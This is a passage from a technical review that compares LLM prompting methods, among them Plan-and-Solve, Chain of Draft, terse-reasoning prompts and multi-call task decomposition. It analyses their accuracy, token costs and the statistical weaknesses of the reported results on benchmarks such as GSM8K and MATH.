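Another comparison tested extracting variables without planning. A prompt that asked the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem step by step scored 50.5 percent on GSM8K. That is 5.9 points below plain chain-of-thought, or almost 80 more wrong answers on the full test set. Also asking for intermediate results raised the score to 54.8 percent, but only the prompts that mentioned a plan beat chain-of-thought. Wang and colleagues conclude that the missing plan caused the drop. However, the prompts also differ in other phrases, and the team notes that GPT-3 was sensitive to wording, so the safer conclusion is that extracting the variables first did not by itself help this model.

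### Retests on later models

The advantage shrank quickly as models improved. Zhong's team ran PS+ on the same six math sets with two newer models. PS+ averaged 81.2 percent accuracy with GPT-3.5-Turbo, against 80.9 for zero-shot chain-of-thought, and 91.4 percent with GPT-4, against 90.6. On the two commonsense sets, which they ran only with GPT-3.5-Turbo, PS+ scored 3.4 points lower than zero-shot chain-of-thought.

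*Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis* (Yin and Carenini, 2025) compared the short Plan-and-Solve instruction with chain-of-thought on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using five benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and programming. Plan-and-Solve averaged 60.1 percent, chain-of-thought 60.4 percent and the question alone 56.8 percent. On the puzzles in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the two prompts scored within 2.5 points of each other with both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

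*Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough retest of Plan-and-Solve on reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. It tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The baseline prompt told the model to reason step by step, and the Plan-and-Solve prompt added the PS+ wording before that same sentence. The main benchmarks were SVAMP, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K that replaces the original numbers with unusual, mostly large ones.

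The planning instruction made no noticeable difference. Across the three benchmarks and four models, scores changed by at most 1.8 points and token counts by at most 9 percent. The 32B model scored 99.0 percent on MATH-500 with both prompts, using 4,384 tokens per question with one and 4,397 with the other. This is probably because these models already plan and check their work unprompted. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) likewise found that "Let's think step by step" brings only marginal gains on models specialized for reasoning.

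### One right answer in five tries

The finding about length is solid, but the one about accuracy is weaker than it looks. Struppek and colleagues had each model answer every question five times and counted a question as solved if at least one answer was correct, a score they call Pass@5.

If a model gets a question right with probability p on each try, it misses all five times with probability (1 − p)⁵, so its chance of passing under Pass@5 is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the same formula for any number of tries. A model that is right on 90 percent of tries passes 99.999 percent of questions, and one that is right on 70 percent passes 99.8 percent. A prompt could therefore triple the wrong answers, from 10 to 30 per 100, and lower the Pass@5 score by only 0.2 points.

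A model that scores 99 percent could have a single-try accuracy anywhere from about 60 to 99 percent. It would be 99 percent if the model always solves 99 percent of the questions and never solves the rest, and about 60 percent if it has the same chance on every question. The three larger models all score near 99 percent on MATH-500, so planning could have a sizable effect on their accuracy, good or bad, that these results don't show.

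*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models by reinforcement learning, treats single-try accuracy as a measure of reliability and the at-least-one score as a measure of what a model can solve. It warns that training can raise single-try accuracy while lowering the at-least-one score. *Don't Pass@k* recommends against comparing models by the at-least-one score, after finding that average accuracy produced more stable rankings on competition mathematics. Struppek's team already had five graded answers per question, and averaging them would show directly whether the planning prompt changed the wrong-answer rate.

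### Extracting the facts in a separate call

If misreading is the main source of errors, a prompt could try to improve the model's reading of the problem instead of its plan. Zhong and colleagues did this with three calls to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The model first restated the core question, then listed the relevant information, and finally solved the original problem with both as hints. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.9 to 82.3 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 94.6 to 97.1 percent for GPT-4, whose wrong answers fell by nearly half. In the hand-sorted sample, misunderstandings fell from 64 to 39 and all errors from 82 to 44. That sample again exaggerates the benefit, since GPT-3.5's errors fell by only about a sixth on the full test set. A version that merged the three prompts into one call did about as well.

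Struppek and colleagues also extract the facts first, but their aim is shorter reasoning. In their example, an apple costs \$2, a pear costs one and a half times as much, and Eve wants to buy fruit to eat more healthily. The first prompt tells the model not to solve anything yet, and the model returns a numbered list with the two prices, followed by the question (the total cost of two apples and two pears). The second call gets only this list, not the original problem, and its prompt tells the model to reason step by step and cite the numbered facts as it uses them. Either the same model or a stronger one, GPT-5 mini, writes the list.

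The table compares this method with the other prompts on MATH-500. Each cell gives the Pass@5 score and the average number of tokens per question. The token counts in the last column include the list. Lists written by GPT-5 mini averaged another 126 tokens.

| Qwen3 model | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-Solve | Facts listed by GPT-5 mini | Facts listed by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 90.2% / 5,643 | 88.4% / 5,522 | 87.2% / 2,665 | 24.4% / 1,055 |
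| 4B | 98.8% / 5,099 | 98.6% / 5,100 | 98.4% / 2,580 | 93.8% / 2,990 |
| 14B | 99.4% / 4,931 | 99.4% / 4,697 | 98.6% / 2,437 | 98.0% / 2,526 |
| 32B | 99.0% / 4,384 | 99.0% / 4,397 | 99.0% / 2,309 | 98.0% / 2,547 |

With lists from GPT-5 mini, the models wrote about half as many tokens on MATH-500 and GSM-Hard and about a third as many on SVAMP. The lists account for only part of this reduction. When Struppek and colleagues used the same short prompt with the 14B model for both the original questions and the lists, tokens fell by a quarter, from 4,246 to 3,184. The more detailed instructions about using and citing the facts account for much of the rest.

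The larger models also scored 5 to 7 points higher on GSM-Hard with these lists, but that gain is little evidence of better reading. GSM-Hard swaps large numbers into the problems, which makes some of them absurd. In one, a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day eats 3, bakes with 4,933,828 and sells the rest at \$2 each. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3 14B treated the large number as a typo, replaced it with 4.933828 and answered \$16.13. With the list of facts, it kept the number and gave the expected answer, −9,867,630. Struppek and colleagues found that the difference between the prompts came mainly from questions with negative answers like this one, and they think a chain-of-thought prompt that told the model to take numbers literally would probably do as well.

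Extraction can also introduce errors, because the second call cannot recover what the first one left out. In some cases the list omitted an instruction to answer in percent, and the model wrote 0.05 instead of 5 percent. The number of errors depends on the size of the model that writes the list. The 4B model working from its own lists failed all five tries on 31 of the 500 questions, compared with 6 under chain-of-thought, and the 0.6B model almost never produced a list in the required format. When the 14B model did all the reasoning, it scored 41.2 percent with lists from the 0.6B model, 92.8 percent with lists from the 4B model and 97.2 percent with its own.

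Including the original question in the second call reduces this risk. With lists from GPT-5 mini, doing so raised the 14B model's score from 98.6 to 99.2 percent, and the model still wrote 41 percent fewer tokens than with chain-of-thought.

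## Chain of Draft prompting and the effect of shorter reasoning steps

Listing the facts in a separate call shortened the reasoning that followed, while Chain of Draft limits the length directly. Xu and colleagues at Zoom based it on the observation that people solving a problem on paper write down only the numbers and symbols they need. In their main test, on grade-school math, short notes cut the output by almost 80 percent but roughly doubled the number of wrong answers.

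### From six numbered steps to one equation

Earlier prompts for short reasoning had capped the whole reply. Xu and colleagues cap each step at five words instead, so a harder problem can still get a longer solution. Their prompt also includes worked examples with handwritten drafts.

Their illustration is a problem about Jason, who had 20 lollipops, gave some to Denny and has 12 left. The chain-of-thought reply takes six numbered steps to work out how many he gave away. It restates both amounts, explains that the answer is the difference between them, sets up the subtraction in words, and only then calculates. The draft reads:

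> 20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8. #### 8

The draft leaves out Jason, Denny and the lollipops but keeps the calculation. The model has to turn the story into an equation without writing anything down first, whereas a longer reply lets it do this in stages.

### What the short notes cost on GSM8K

The table gives the GSM8K results with worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows output tokens per correct answer, calculated by dividing output tokens per question by accuracy.

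| Model and prompt | Accuracy (%) | Wrong per 100 | Tokens per question | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 53.3 | 46.7 | 1.1 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, Chain of Draft | 91.1 | 8.9 | 43.9 | 48 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 95.4 | 4.6 | 205.1 | 215 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct answer | 64.6 | 35.4 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Chain of Draft | 91.4 | 8.6 | 39.8 | 44 |
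| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain-of-thought | 95.8 | 4.2 | 190.0 | 198 |

The drop of about 4 points in accuracy nearly doubles GPT-4o's errors and slightly more than doubles Claude's. The two models lost almost the same amount, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Chain of Draft also cut GPT-4o's response time from 4.2 seconds to 1.0 and Claude's from 3.1 to 1.6.

Tokens per correct answer is a poor guide to which prompt to use. The direct answer scores best by far, at 2 tokens, although it gets a third to a half of the questions wrong. Any score that divides accuracy by tokens has this flaw. *CangjieBench* (2026), a test of how well models write code in a little-known programming language, counts correct programs per 1,000 input tokens. On that score, a plain request was the most efficient method for Kimi-K2, even though it solved only 15 to 17 percent of the tasks.

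A more useful measure is the number of extra tokens needed for each additional correct answer. Moving GPT-4o from direct answers to Chain of Draft adds about 43 tokens per question and raises accuracy by 37.8 points, or roughly 110 tokens for each additional correct answer. Moving from there to chain-of-thought adds another 161 tokens per question and raises accuracy by 4.3 points, or about 3,750 tokens for each. For Claude, the two moves take about 140 and 3,400 tokens per additional correct answer.

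Sypherd and colleagues make the same distinction between average and marginal token use, measured in tokens per percentage point of accuracy. On three open models and three benchmarks, chain-of-thought with examples used 65 tokens per question for each point it gained over a direct answer. Sampling ten such replies and taking a vote used about 6,700 tokens for each further point. Chain-of-thought on GSM8K used 37 tokens for each point it gained over Chain of Draft, so by this measure its longer reasoning still raises accuracy efficiently.

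### Where short steps did as well or better

Xu and colleagues tested three other tasks. Two come from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. In one, the model judges whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and in the other it works out a date. The third task is a set of 250 coin-flip puzzles that the researchers generated. Each cell gives accuracy and average output tokens.

| Task | Model | Chain-of-thought | Chain of Draft |
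|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | GPT-4o | 95.9% / 28.7 | 98.3% / 15.0 |
| Sports | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.2% / 189.4 | 97.3% / 14.3 |
| Dates | GPT-4o | 90.2% / 75.7 | 88.1% / 30.2 |
| Dates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.0% / 172.5 | 89.7% / 31.3 |
| Coin flips | GPT-4o | 100% / 52.4 | 100% / 16.8 |
| Coin flips | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% / 135.3 | 100% / 18.9 |

On sports questions, both models gave fewer than half as many wrong answers with drafts as with chain-of-thought. These questions need one or two recalled facts and no arithmetic, so a longer reply may have little to add. On date questions, Claude made fewer errors with drafts and GPT-4o made more. Neither model missed a coin puzzle with either prompt, so those puzzles were too easy to show a difference.

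The paper's headline claim, that Chain of Draft can use as little as 7.6 percent of the tokens, comes from one result in this table, where Claude used 14.3 tokens on the sports questions against 189.4 with chain-of-thought. Much of that gap is due to Claude's long answers under the chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-4o needed only 28.7 tokens with chain-of-thought on the same questions, so Chain of Draft cut its token use by about half. On GSM8K, both models used about 21 percent as many tokens with Chain of Draft as with chain-of-thought, which is a better estimate for multi-step problems.

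### Without examples, and on small models

Chain of Draft depends heavily on the worked examples in its prompt. When Xu and colleagues removed them, GPT-4o scored 84.4 percent on GSM8K with Chain of Draft and 94.8 percent with chain-of-thought, a threefold difference in wrong answers. Claude scored 65.5 percent with Chain of Draft, compared with 90.4 percent with chain-of-thought and 61.9 percent when it answered directly. Without the examples, Claude's Chain of Draft responses also grew from 40 to 74 tokens per question.

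Chain of Draft also did badly on small models, with four models of 3 billion parameters or fewer scoring 8 to 27 percentage points lower than with chain-of-thought. Zoom's own 2.3-billion-parameter model had the largest drop, from 77.7 to 50.9 percent.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained few texts in this terse style, so the models could not produce useful drafts without examples to copy. They expect further training on such drafts to help small models. If they are right about Claude, other prompts that demand terse reasoning without examples should also fail.

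Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought*. They compared several short-reasoning prompts without examples, including their own, Chain of Draft and one that limits the answer to 45 words. Their own prompt tells the model to solve the problem in its "hidden layer", write the bare minimum, use symbols and drop articles. It also awards one point for each token saved and deducts 100 for each mistake. The table gives accuracy and output tokens on GSM8K.

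| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 96.0% / 274 | 91.0% / 245 | 96.0% / 422 |
| Chain of Draft | 85.9% / 78 | 67.7% / 75 | 95.4% / 806 |
| 45-word limit | 94.1% / 91 | 89.4% / 138 | 95.0% / 669 |
| Gong and colleagues' prompt | 93.4% / 57 | 95.0% / 69 | 91.4% / 246 |

The Chain of Draft scores for GPT-4o and Claude closely match those of Xu's team, so the collapse in accuracy is real. But Claude scored 27 points higher with another terse prompt that used slightly fewer tokens. It could evidently reason briefly without examples, and something about the five-word instruction lowered its accuracy. Perhaps Claude took the limit too literally and skipped necessary steps, while the other prompt's heavy penalty for mistakes led it to keep them.

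On harder problems, Claude still did worse with Gong's prompt than with chain-of-thought. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, it scored 86.0 percent with chain-of-thought, 69.3 percent with Chain of Draft and 74.8 percent with Gong's prompt. So the wording of the Chain of Draft prompt explains much of the failure on GSM8K, but on AQuA brevity itself seems to reduce accuracy.

o3-mini, a reasoning model, wrote almost twice as many tokens when told to keep its drafts short. Such models do most of their reasoning in a hidden passage before the visible reply, and the provider bills for it. An instruction about the visible steps may not shorten that passage and, as here, can be followed by a longer one.

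### Is there a minimum number of tokens per problem?

Soon after Chain of Draft appeared, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) tested 31 prompts in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* Most of the prompts shorten reasoning by asking the model to be concise, use only bullet points, write only numbers or equations, ignore grammar, answer in Chinese, or stay under a given number of words, letters, tokens or steps. They ran them on samples of 500 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and the math part of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam.

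On the MMLU-Pro questions, GPT-4o scored 81 percent with ordinary chain-of-thought, using 586 tokens. Telling it to "be concise" gave 80 percent with 415 tokens, and telling it to ignore grammar gave 79 percent with 189 tokens. Asking for just the answer gave 42 percent with 10 tokens. When Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against length, nearly all the prompts fell along a single curve. They concluded that the length of the reasoning affects accuracy far more than its form does.

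To explain the curve, they propose that every question has a *token complexity* for a given model, which is a minimum reply length in tokens. The model answers correctly if its reply is at least that long and incorrectly if it is shorter. On one MATH question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and the rule failed for only 2 of the 31 prompts.

In an invented example, three questions have thresholds of 20, 50 and 200 tokens, the minimum a model must write to answer each correctly. A prompt that always produces 60 tokens gets the first two right, with 50 more tokens than necessary in total on those two, and gets the third wrong. A prompt that always produces 200 tokens gets all three right but uses 600 tokens. Writing only as much as each question requires would take 270 tokens. The average threshold, here 90 tokens, is therefore the lowest average length that still gives full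 accuracy.

By this calculation, GPT-4o needs an average of 24 tokens on GSM8K, compared with the 266 it wrote with chain-of-thought. On MATH it needs 172, compared with 635. Chain of Draft uses 44 tokens on GSM8K, which is above the minimum, but it uses some of them on questions that don't need them. Lee and colleagues doubt that any prompt can reach the minimum, since the model would have to know in advance how many tokens each question needs. When the model estimated its own token budget before answering, it matched length to difficulty no better than when it was told to ignore grammar.

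*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea of a minimum. It proves that, for an idealized model that can take in only a fixed amount of its input at each step, the number of reasoning tokens needed for certain problems grows at least in proportion to the number of items in the input. One such problem is deciding whether a list holds more ones than zeros.

Lee and colleagues report that a sharp threshold separates right replies from wrong ones with 90 to 97 percent accuracy, but this evidence is weaker than it appears. They chose each threshold to fit the same 31 replies they then used to check it, and any low threshold perfectly fits a question that the model always gets right. Their highest scores are on GSM8K, where such questions are common.

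Accuracy also depends on more than the length of the reasoning. In tests by Gong and colleagues, Claude scored 67.7 percent with 75 tokens under one prompt and 95.0 percent with 69 tokens under another. With worked examples, Xu's drafts reached 91.4 percent with 40 tokens. Lee's curve holds for instructions that the model follows sensibly, but accuracy under a given prompt can fall well below it.

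### Terse reasoning on newer models

Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, repeated the experiment with newer models and no examples. Their baseline was full-sentence reasoning. A "telegraphic" version drops articles, prepositions and similar words, a stricter one allows only nouns, verbs and numbers, and the strictest allows only the answer, in about 15 tokens. The table gives accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

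| Model | Full sentences (%) | Telegraphic (%) | Keywords only (%) | Answer only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 95.6 | 93.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 69.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 90.8 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 38.5 |

Sonnet 4.6 lost no accuracy when it wrote in keywords, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost 25 points with Chain of Draft and no examples. The smaller Haiku made nearly twice as many errors with keywords. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, fell from 82.4 percent to 72.3 percent with telegraphic replies and to 46.9 percent with keywords, so small models still lose accuracy when their replies are shortened.

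GPT-4o's apparent gain from terse writing probably comes from the experimental setup. Adeyemi and colleagues limited full-sentence replies to 400 tokens, which would have cut off some long solutions, and their GPT-4o baseline is about 4 points below what Xu's team measured. Adeyemi's paper also labels one model "GPT-5.4" but lists its version as one from August 2025 named simply GPT-5.

On average across five benchmarks, terse replies cut the cost per question by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for GPT-4o and the two Claude models. They cut GPT-5.4's cost on only two of the five, because hidden reasoning accounted for most of it.

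*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) makes a stronger claim, that brevity improves large models by 26 points. It measured this on 115 of 1,485 questions, chosen because small models did better on them than large ones. Large models got unusually many of these questions wrong, so almost any change of prompt would tend to help them. The paper's finding that brevity reverses the ranking of small and large models on GSM8K is based on 13 problems.

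### Draft-style prompts for code

Chain of Draft saves a smaller share of tokens on programming tasks. In *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering*, Yang (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 300 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. Chain-of-thought replies averaged 1,188 tokens and Chain of Draft replies 658, or 55 percent as many. Every reply includes code, which five-word reasoning steps cannot shorten. A direct answer took 277 tokens. If the code takes about that many in every reply, Chain of Draft still used 42 percent as many reasoning tokens as chain-of-thought, twice the share on GSM8K.

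A language model graded the code from about 50 of the tasks, giving chain-of-thought 8.7 out of 10, Chain of Draft 8.2 and direct answers 6.5. Yang did not run the projects' tests on the fixes, so it is unknown how many more fixes failed with less reasoning. He also multiplies quality by savings to get an index. Chain-of-thought scores zero on it because savings are measured relative to chain-of-thought, and direct answers rank first despite having the lowest-graded code.

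Coding agents work through a task in many steps, reading files and running commands. In 2026 a popular add-on called Caveman, which makes these agents write in clipped phrases, advertised token savings of 65 percent. *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026), by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, tested it on 82 pairs of runs with Claude Sonnet 5. Output fell by 8.5 percent. The agent using Caveman scored higher on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64. A first trial on 10 tasks had shown a saving of almost 30 percent, which the larger run did not reproduce.

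Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 and found a saving of 14 percent. Only 13 percent of the agent's normal output was prose; the rest was code and commands. On a third of the tasks the terse agent wrote more, in one case twice as much, after exploring parts of the program it didn't need to change.

In his test, the normal agent solved 86 of 92 tasks and the terse one solved 83. Both solved 79, so the terse agent solved 4 tasks that the normal one had failed but lost 7 others. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 55 percent of the time. The result is consistent with the terse prompt doing no harm, but also with it raising failures by half, from 6 to 9.

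### When the saving is worth the added errors

On GSM8K, GPT-4o used 161 fewer output tokens per question with Chain of Draft than with chain-of-thought, but gave 4.3 more wrong answers per 100. At the price that Adeyemi and colleagues list for GPT-4o, \$10 per million output tokens, Chain of Draft saves about 16 cents per 100 questions, or a little under 4 cents per extra mistake. If a wrong answer costs more than that to find and correct, chain-of-thought is cheaper. The shorter worked examples in the Chain of Draft prompt save a little more, but not enough to change this conclusion for work where errors matter.

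Drafts make more sense when a user is waiting, since they cut GPT-4o's response time by three seconds, and on simple recall tasks such as the sports questions, where they did not reduce accuracy. They also make sense when a program can check the answer. Lee and colleagues tested a scheme in which the model first answers without reasoning and reasons at length only if a perfect checker rejects the answer. This scheme came close to their theoretical limit.

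The same scheme can start with a draft. On the GSM8K figures, GPT-4o would write 44 tokens for every question and another 205 for the 9 percent it gets wrong in the draft, an average of about 62. Accuracy would be at least chain-of-thought's 95.4 percent, because every question that either prompt solves would be answered correctly. The true average token count would be somewhat higher, since the rejected questions are probably harder and need longer replies.

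For models that reason before they reply, the provider's setting for how much to reason controls the amount of reasoning more directly than the wording of the prompt does. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, advises removing step-by-step instructions from prompts for Anthropic's newest models, because they add tokens to reasoning that the model does anyway. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a medium effort setting and an instruction to write only a few concise sentences together cut costs by about 24 percent.

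More reasoning still improves accuracy on hard questions, but at a much higher cost than on GSM8K. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 53 percent at low effort for \$0.30 per question and about 61 percent at maximum effort for \$2.23. The extra effort cost roughly \$24 per additional correct answer.

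## Six ways of splitting a task, run on one model

Chain of Draft lowers the number of tokens a model spends on each question. Methods that split a task over several calls raise it, so they need to remove a good many errors to be worth using. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, measured both errors and tokens for six methods, all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. (A different Liu team ran the voting experiments with least-to-most prompting.)

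### How each method calls the model

Three of the methods call the model once. The direct prompt tells the model to "output the final answer directly", and the chain-of-thought prompt is "Let's think step by step" with no examples. The Plan-and-Solve prompt, adapted from Wang and colleagues, asks for a labeled plan and a labeled solution in one reply.

With ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the model chooses one step at a time. Yao and colleagues designed it in 2022 for models that can use tools such as a search engine. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and then chooses the next step. Liu and colleagues gave the model no tools, so every action is a subtask that it carries out itself. On the pens problem, it might first find the total number of pens, 144, and only then decide to subtract.

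In plan-and-execute, the first call returns only a numbered list of all the subtasks. A program then makes one call per subtask, each containing the original question, the earlier results and the current subtask. The pens problem would take four calls, one for the plan and three for the calculations. The later calls follow the same list even if a result shows that the plan was wrong.

The sixth method is plan-and-execute with a dependency graph. In the planning call, the model also lists which subtasks each subtask depends on, so a program can run independent ones at the same time. The subtasks in the pens problem form a chain because each calculation needs the one before it. For a question about the combined stock of two shops, the plan could branch, with one subtask for each shop and a third to add the results.

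### Which method won on which task

The table gives the average score over five runs, in percent. The MATH column covers 617 problems from the benchmark's hardest level. HumanEval tests whether the model can write short programs. HotpotQA scores measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. In the trivia task, the model writes a story that must mention the answers to five or ten questions, and the score is the share of correct answers that appear in the story.

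| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Trivia, 5 questions | Trivia, 10 questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8 | 17.1 | 83.6 | 46.5 | 51.4 | 60.3 |
| Chain-of-thought | 93.5 | 50.1 | 86.2 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 63.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 92.1 | 49.4 | 84.5 | 48.8 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| ReAct | 91.6 | 44.7 | 89.9 | 61.5 | 62.7 | 53.3 |
| Plan-and-execute | 92.5 | 52.1 | 82.5 | 62.5 | 54.3 | 63.0 |
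| Plan-and-execute, graph | 90.8 | 48.0 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 65.2 |

Chain-of-thought leads on GSM8K, where every multi-call method gives more wrong answers. The graph version makes about 9.2 errors per 100 problems against 6.6 for chain-of-thought, or roughly 35 more on the full test set. Plan-and-execute leads by two points on MATH, and ReAct leads by almost four on HumanEval. On HotpotQA, ReAct scores 7 points below the direct answer. This may be because the passages are already in the prompt, so without a search tool its actions bring in no new information.

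Liu and colleagues also average each method's scores. The graph version has the highest average, 69.4, compared with 65.7 for chain-of-thought, but this average counts the trivia task twice. On the other four benchmarks, chain-of-thought averages 73.2 and the graph version 72.1.

Standard benchmarks may be too easy for splitting to help. In *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026), a single agent (a model working alone) beat a workflow of several agents by 12 percent on ordinary benchmark tasks. With equal budgets, the workflow did better on harder tasks that the researchers built by combining simpler ones.

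### Why the trivia task splits so well

One of the trivia items asks for a Harry Potter story that includes the answers to five questions, such as who was behind The Chipmunks, who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister and what the singer Kathleen Ferrier died of. The task is easy to split because none of the answers depends on another. A mistake on one question doesn't affect the rest, whereas a wrong total in a word problem makes everything calculated from it wrong.

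Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found a similar contrast with larger tasks. Dividing work among several agents raised scores by up to 80.8 percent, in relative terms, on financial analysis that separates into parts, but lowered them by 39 to 70 percent on a planning game in which each step constrains the next.

The graph version did not give each trivia question its own call, however. It averaged 4.2 calls with five questions and 4.0 with ten, which means one call for the plan and about three for subtasks. It also averaged between 4.0 and 4.2 calls on every other benchmark. The template in the planning prompt has three subtasks, where the second depends on the first and the third depends on both. The published Harry Potter plan has the same structure: identify the questions, find the answers, write the story. The model seems mostly to have copied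 the template, so the experiment is weak evidence about running subtasks in parallel.

The gain more likely came from the model answering the questions before it began the story. With the single-call methods, it rarely seems to have done this. Chain-of-thought used only about 95 more tokens per story than the direct prompt, so the model probably went almost straight to the story. In a published Plan-and-Solve reply, the plan was to introduce Pikachu, work in "elements from the questions" and write an ending, with no step for finding the answers. A single prompt that asked for the answers first and then the story might have closed much of the gap, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

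Splitting the task also could not supply facts the model lacked. In the Harry Potter example, the second subtask named David Lloyd George as Balfour's successor, but the successor was Henry Campbell-Bannerman. The call that wrote the story received the wrong name as a finished result.

### What the error bars leave out

The reported error bars are narrow, between 0.15 and 0.58 points. Liu and colleagues ran each method five times on the same questions, but they set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. The five runs were therefore nearly identical. They still differed a little because, as Potamitis and colleagues point out, commercial services seldom guarantee that a fixed seed gives identical output.

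Miller separates the two kinds of noise in a formula. With n questions and K runs per question, the variance of an average score is

(V + R/K) / n

where V is the variation between questions and R is the variation between repeated answers to the same question. More runs shrink only the second term. A fixed seed makes R look small from the start, and neither step touches V, which reflects the luck of which questions are in the benchmark. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, includes a similar check with three seeds at temperature zero. The scores varied by less than half a point, and its authors warn against using that figure to judge whether two models differ.

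With 617 problems and 50 percent accuracy, the 95 percent interval is about 3.9 points either way, at least ten times the error bars on the two leading MATH scores. Both methods answered the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise, but the two-point lead is only about 12 problems. Chance could easily produce a lead of that size if one method was right and the other wrong on more than about 40 problems, which is likely at 50 percent accuracy.

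ReAct's lead over chain-of-thought on HumanEval is even smaller in absolute terms. The scores in the appendix fit whole numbers of problems out of 131, so the test probably used a common 131-problem subset instead of all 164. ReAct solved 118 of the 131 and chain-of-thought 113. Even if ReAct solved every problem that chain-of-thought solved, plus five more, the difference would fall just short of the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

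The trivia result is much less likely to be due to chance. Miller advises grouping questions that belong together, since their errors may be related. Here each group is one story. Even if only the 100 stories counted as independent, each score would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. The graph version leads chain-of-thought by 15 points with five questions per story, and by 12.5 points on a separate set of stories with ten.

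### What the extra calls cost

Each cell gives the average number of tokens per question and the average number of calls.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | Trivia, 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 106 / 1 | 240 / 1 | 328 / 1 | 497 / 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 396 / 1 | 890 / 1 | 725 / 1 | 591 / 1 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 468 / 1 | 974 / 1 | 767 / 1 | 740 / 1 |
| ReAct | 2,700 / 6.8 | 5,866 / 6.8 | 3,422 / 6.1 | 3,552 / 5.8 |
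| Plan-and-execute | 2,443 / 5.1 | 10,521 / 6.3 | 7,887 / 6.0 | 8,630 / 6.8 |
| Plan-and-execute, graph | 1,943 / 4.1 | 4,330 / 4.1 | 3,857 / 4.1 | 3,432 / 4.2 |

On GSM8K, plan-and-execute used six times as many tokens as chain-of-thought and was slightly less accurate. Most of the increase comes from reading the same text again. On each call, the model reads the question and all the earlier results. If the question is 100 tokens long and the model writes 200 tokens for each of four subtasks, it reads 100, 300, 500 and 700 tokens, or 1,600 in total, to write 800. With eight subtasks it would read 6,400 tokens, four times as many, to write twice as much. Providers usually charge less for tokens read than for tokens written, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference in tokens.

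The number of extra tokens used per additional correct answer varied widely. On MATH, plan-and-execute used about 480,000 more tokens than chain-of-thought for each additional problem it solved. On HumanEval, ReAct used about 74,000 more for each additional correct program. On the five-question trivia task, the graph version used about 3,900 more for each additional correct answer.

Some of the repeated reading is avoidable. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compares separate calls with a single continuing conversation, in which the server can reuse its processed form of the earlier text. One multi-step workflow, also on GPT-4o-mini, scored 93.6 percent on GSM8K with separate calls and 92.9 percent as one conversation, while the cost of the whole test fell from \$1.13 to \$0.70. The researchers calculated the lower cost by assuming perfect reuse. When they ran Qwen3 8B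 themselves and timed the same workflow, it took about 55 seconds with separate calls and 54 as one conversation.

Repeated reading also adds to the cost of newer coding agents. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) describes a job in which agents had to process many small, independent files. A simple loop cost only about 40 percent as much as a team of agents, even though the job seemed well suited to splitting. Every new agent had to read the same background material before starting, and that material was large compared with each file.

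### Letting the model choose the method

Since no method was best everywhere, Liu and colleagues built a program that picks among the six. It first describes the methods to the model and asks which suits the task. It then runs the chosen method and uses another call to rate the answer from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.7, the program tries a different method, moving from the direct answer to the single-call reasoning prompts and then to the multi-call methods.

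The table compares this approach with the most accurate of the six on each benchmark. The scores come from the researchers' cost tables and differ slightly from the five-run averages.

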